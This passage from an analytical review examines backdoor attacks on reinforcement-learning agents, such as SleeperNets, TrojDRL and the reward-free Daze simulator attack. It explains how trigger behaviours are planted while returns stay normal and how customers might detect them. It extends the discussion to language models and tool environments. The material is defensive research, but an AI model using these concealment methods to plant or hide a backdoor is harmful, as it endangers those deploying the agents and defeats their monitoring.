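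Rathbun and colleagues also cap each average at 100%, which hides any case where poisoned agents did better than clean ones. Those cases matter for monitoring, because an unexplained improvement also departs from the clean curve.

Highway merging is more informative, since the ratio there varied by only 0.4 points. SleeperNets scored 99.0%, and its score stayed between 97.8% and 99.4% in a separate test with five sizes of altered reward. The poison may therefore actually reduce return by about 1%. But all five results are divided by the clean agents' return, so a few lucky clean runs could produce the same pattern.

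Averages also hide differences in success between runs. TrojDRL's 73.0% on Car Racing has a standard deviation of 46.7 points. Three rates between 0 and 100% can have that average and that spread only if two are close to 100% and the third is about 19%. The backdoor evidently took hold in two runs and mostly failed in the other. (The spread of the 26.6% return ratio is less certain, because the paper gives it as 26.1 points in one table and 62.2 in another.)

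The evidence that SleeperNets works is stronger than the evidence that it keeps returns normal. It succeeded in all 18 runs, which implies a true success rate of at least 81% if the six environments are comparable. But the table shows results for each method's best settings. With another setting on Bitcoin trading, SleeperNets had an average success rate of 66.7% with a standard deviation of 57.7 points, which is consistent with one of the three runs failing completely.

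### Why the best ordinary behavior stays the same

A fixed bonus for obeying the trigger can change how an agent behaves when the trigger is absent. An agent that earns the bonus every time may take a longer route to the finish to meet the trigger more often, which lowers its return on the ordinary task. A fixed bonus can also be too small to work. If obeying the trigger ends the episode and ignoring it lets the agent keep collecting rewards, ignoring it may bring a higher return. Rathbun and colleagues prove that for any fixed bonus, there is a task where the backdoor fails and another where it damages ordinary behavior.

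SleeperNets varies its altered rewards with the situation so that, on average, they cancel out for an agent in an ordinary state. Let V(s) be the expected discounted return of an agent that starts in state s of the clean environment, and let V′(s) be the same quantity in the poisoned one. The proof shows that

V′(s) = V(s)

for every ordinary state and every way of behaving, good or bad. Since the poison doesn't change what any behavior earns from an ordinary state, it doesn't change which behavior is best there. In a triggered state, the expected return equals the probability of choosing the target action, so the best behavior is to choose it every time.

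The resulting theorem is that a policy is optimal in the poisoned environment exactly when it is optimal for the original task in ordinary states and always takes the target action in triggered ones.

The proof assumes that triggered states never occur naturally and that each one corresponds to a single ordinary state. It also assumes that the altered rewards reflect the exact expected return of the agent's current behavior, which a real attacker can only estimate. Finally, training has to find the optimal behavior, which practical algorithms only approximate. The theorem therefore gives a reason to expect normal returns but doesn't guarantee them, as the drop to 77.4% in highway merging illustrates.

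Under those assumptions, this poison would be harder to detect in the average than case B, whose shift was tiny but not zero. Here the expected shift in discounted return is exactly zero, and extra rollouts would only measure that zero more precisely. (An undiscounted sum would keep a small remainder.)

The poisoned share can also shrink during training. Rathbun and colleagues skipped the poisoning whenever the attack's current success rate was 100%, which cut the share to 0.001% of states in Breakout and 0.0006% in Bitcoin trading. In the earlier formula for the shift, the poison fraction would fall as uptake rose.

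### Scanning single rewards

The altered rewards that cancel out on average can be very large individually. Rathbun and colleagues give this as the main limitation of SleeperNets, because the method doesn't cap altered rewards and a customer who scans for outliers might find them.

Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2024), in *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, looked at individual rewards in Qbert, where normal values lie between 0 and 1. The TrojDRL and SleeperNets attacks produced rewards as high as 6 and as low as −5. A rule that flags any reward outside the normal range detected both attacks without false alarms.

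Scanning for individual rewards that a clean game can't produce takes far less data than comparing averages. If three steps in 10,000 earn a reward of 6, they raise the average reward per step by less than 0.002, which ordinary noise could easily hide. But no clean game can produce a 6, so a single 6 shows that something is wrong.

Many training programs also clip rewards to a fixed range, which weakens these poisons even if nobody looks for them. When Rathbun and colleagues kept the altered rewards within the normal range, SleeperNets' success rate was 56% in Qbert, 11% in Pacman and zero in Frogger. It was still 100% in Breakout, perhaps because a player can often stand still there for several steps without harm.

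The same paper introduces a method designed to stay within the range, so a range check would not flag it. It reached 100% success in five of seven environments. The method also changes some of the recorded actions, so that the training data show the target action where the agent did something else. A customer who kept a separate log of the agent's real actions could find these changes by comparing the log with the training data.

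### A simulator that leaves the rewards alone

In *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors without altering any rewards. Many robot simulators only receive an action and return the next state, while the customer's own software computes the reward. A malicious supplier of such a simulator can't see or change the rewards, but still controls what happens after each action.

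In the Daze method, the simulator occasionally shows the trigger. If the agent takes the target action, the episode continues as if the trigger hadn't appeared. If it does anything else, the simulator replaces the agent's actions with random ones for a few steps, which usually lowers the reward. The customer's software scores the resulting states correctly. *UBA-ORL* (2026) lists seven methods for planting backdoors in agents and describes only Daze as reward-free.

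The theorem for Daze resembles the one for SleeperNets. The best behavior in the poisoned simulator always takes the target action when triggered and is also best for the original task. The theorem's main assumption, that acting at random is never part of the best behavior, holds for almost any task worth training on.

Rathbun and colleagues trained agents with five seeds on each of nine tasks. The returns below come from the original task without the trigger.

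| Task | Attack success | Return, poisoned | Return, clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah (simulated robot) | 92.4% | 1,628 ± 100 | 1,736 ± 95 |
| Hopper (simulated robot) | 94.1% | 2,322 ± 345 | 2,085 ± 287 |
| Reacher (simulated robot) | 98.5% | −5.1 ± 0.7 | −5.4 ± 1.5 |
| Crossing an intersection | 92.3% | 226.7 ± 14.2 | 238.4 ± 2.1 |
| Carrying a ball on a plate | 93.2% | 392.7 ± 89.1 | 441.3 ± 19.1 |
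| Qbert | 99.3% | 18,052 ± 883 | 17,322 ± 1,773 |
| Frogger | 99.9% | 479.8 ± 88.1 | 380.4 ± 89.1 |
| Pacman | 99.4% | 591.8 ± 169.3 | 628.7 ± 236.5 |
| Breakout | 97.6% | 465.6 ± 31.1 | 476.5 ± 9.4 |

The poisoned agents had a lower average return than clean agents on five tasks and a higher one on four. If the standard deviations describe variation between seeds, none of the nine differences exceeds two standard errors. Rathbun and colleagues report no drop in return for the three simulated robots, although Half Cheetah's average was 6% lower. With five poisoned and five clean runs, a drop would have to be about 10% on Half Cheetah and about 26% on the ball-carrying task to be reliably detected, so smaller losses are possible.

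The spread of returns between runs may reveal poisoning better than the average does. On the intersection task, returns had a standard deviation of 14.2 with the poison and 2.1 without it. The spread was also wider with the poison on the ball-carrying task and Breakout, but by less. On the other six tasks, the poisoned runs varied about as much as the clean ones or less. A buyer with only one run could not make this comparison.

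SleeperNets was much less stealthy in the intersection task, even though it could alter rewards. The attack succeeded 99.8% of the time, but the average return fell by a third, to 158.6. On the three simulated robots, a version adapted for continuous movements succeeded less than 8% of the time. A method's results in one set of environments therefore only weakly predict its results in another.

Rathbun and colleagues then moved the two agents trained on the intersection and ball-carrying tasks from the simulator to physical robots. A plus-shaped piece of foam in view of the camera made the intersection agent drive into another robot and the ball-carrying agent drop its ball.

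Older methods have done worse on real machines. In *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*, Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained a small wheeled robot to reach a goal using a camera and a laser distance sensor, and the attacker could affect only the camera image. SleeperNets triggered the planted behavior in 21.3% of trials, compared with 83.5% for their own method. They describe performance without the trigger as comparable to a clean robot's. But with each of two training algorithms, all four poisoned robots reached the goal 2 to 11 percentage points less often than the clean one.

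### What the curve would show during training

The returns for Daze were measured on finished agents in a clean task, so they don't show what a customer would have seen during training. The random actions lower the reward while the agent still ignores the trigger, and this effect shrinks as the agent learns to obey it. Random actions made up between 0.12% and 2.3% of training steps, so any dip in reward was probably small.

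With a poison like this, the gap in average reward between the poisoned run and a clean one would shrink as the backdoor spreads, whereas with a bonus it would grow. Suppose the trigger appears in 2% of rollouts, and ignoring it lowers the pass rate from 50% to zero. If the agent goes from following the trigger 20% of the time to 90%, its overall pass rate starts 0.8 points below that of a clean run and ends 0.1 points below it. A buyer who compared only the final rewards with those of clean runs would therefore find less difference the better the backdoor worked.

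Checks on individual rewards would not help either, because each reward is correct for the state that produced it. Rathbun and colleagues also note that robot simulators often add random disturbances to prepare the robot for the real world, and that tampering could be mistaken for one of these. They recommend simulators whose code the customer can read, but acknowledge that reading the code may not catch all tampering. A customer with a second simulator from a trusted source could replay the logged actions in it and look for steps where the results differ.

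### What carries over to language models

The explanation for normal returns applies fairly directly to language models. A reward that depends on a trigger gives the model no incentive to behave differently when the trigger is absent, and Guo and colleagues' models likewise kept their task accuracy. The exact cancellation in SleeperNets does not work in the usual language model setup, because it spreads compensating changes over the many rewards of an episode, and a language model often gets one reward for a whole rollout. A bonus added to that single reward raises the average reward.

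The access these methods need also limits the comparison. *BAFFLE* (2022) notes that research on such backdoors often assumes the attacker can break into the environment or manipulate the training process. SleeperNets requires an attacker with access to the customer's computer who edits the training data after each episode. A company that sells environments has no such access, so TrojDRL's tampered environment and Daze's simulator are closer to its situation.

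Daze may be relevant to language models that use software tools, because whoever supplies a copied website or command-line environment controls how it responds. In principle, the supplier could make a task harder for rollouts that ignore a trigger, even if an honest grader scored the results. None of these experiments tested this on a language model. Software is often easier to check than a robot simulator, though, since a buyer can rerun the logged commands in a clean copy and compare the output.

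Game-playing agents also find the planted behavior far more easily than language models do. Breakout has four actions, so an agent that acts at random takes the target action a quarter of the time and has a 90% chance of taking it at least once in eight attempts. For a language-model behavior with a starting probability of 0.001, that chance was 0.8%. Most language-model behaviors that a poisoner might want also consist of many steps. According to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), the evaluation team of a US research program on backdoors had early success planting simple backdoors in small agents, but mixed results with a "treacherous turn", in which an agent behaves well until conditions suit a different plan.

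A scan for extreme reward values would catch less in language model training, because many graders return values between 0 and 1, and a bonus of 0.01 on a wrong answer stays inside that range.

"Normal returns" is also a weaker claim for these agents than for a language model, because their returns vary so much between runs. For a language model, a return ratio of 96.5% would correspond to a fall in pass rate from 60% to 57.9%. With three clean runs for comparison, a buyer could detect that fall if the between-run spread was 0.5 points, but not if it was 1 point.
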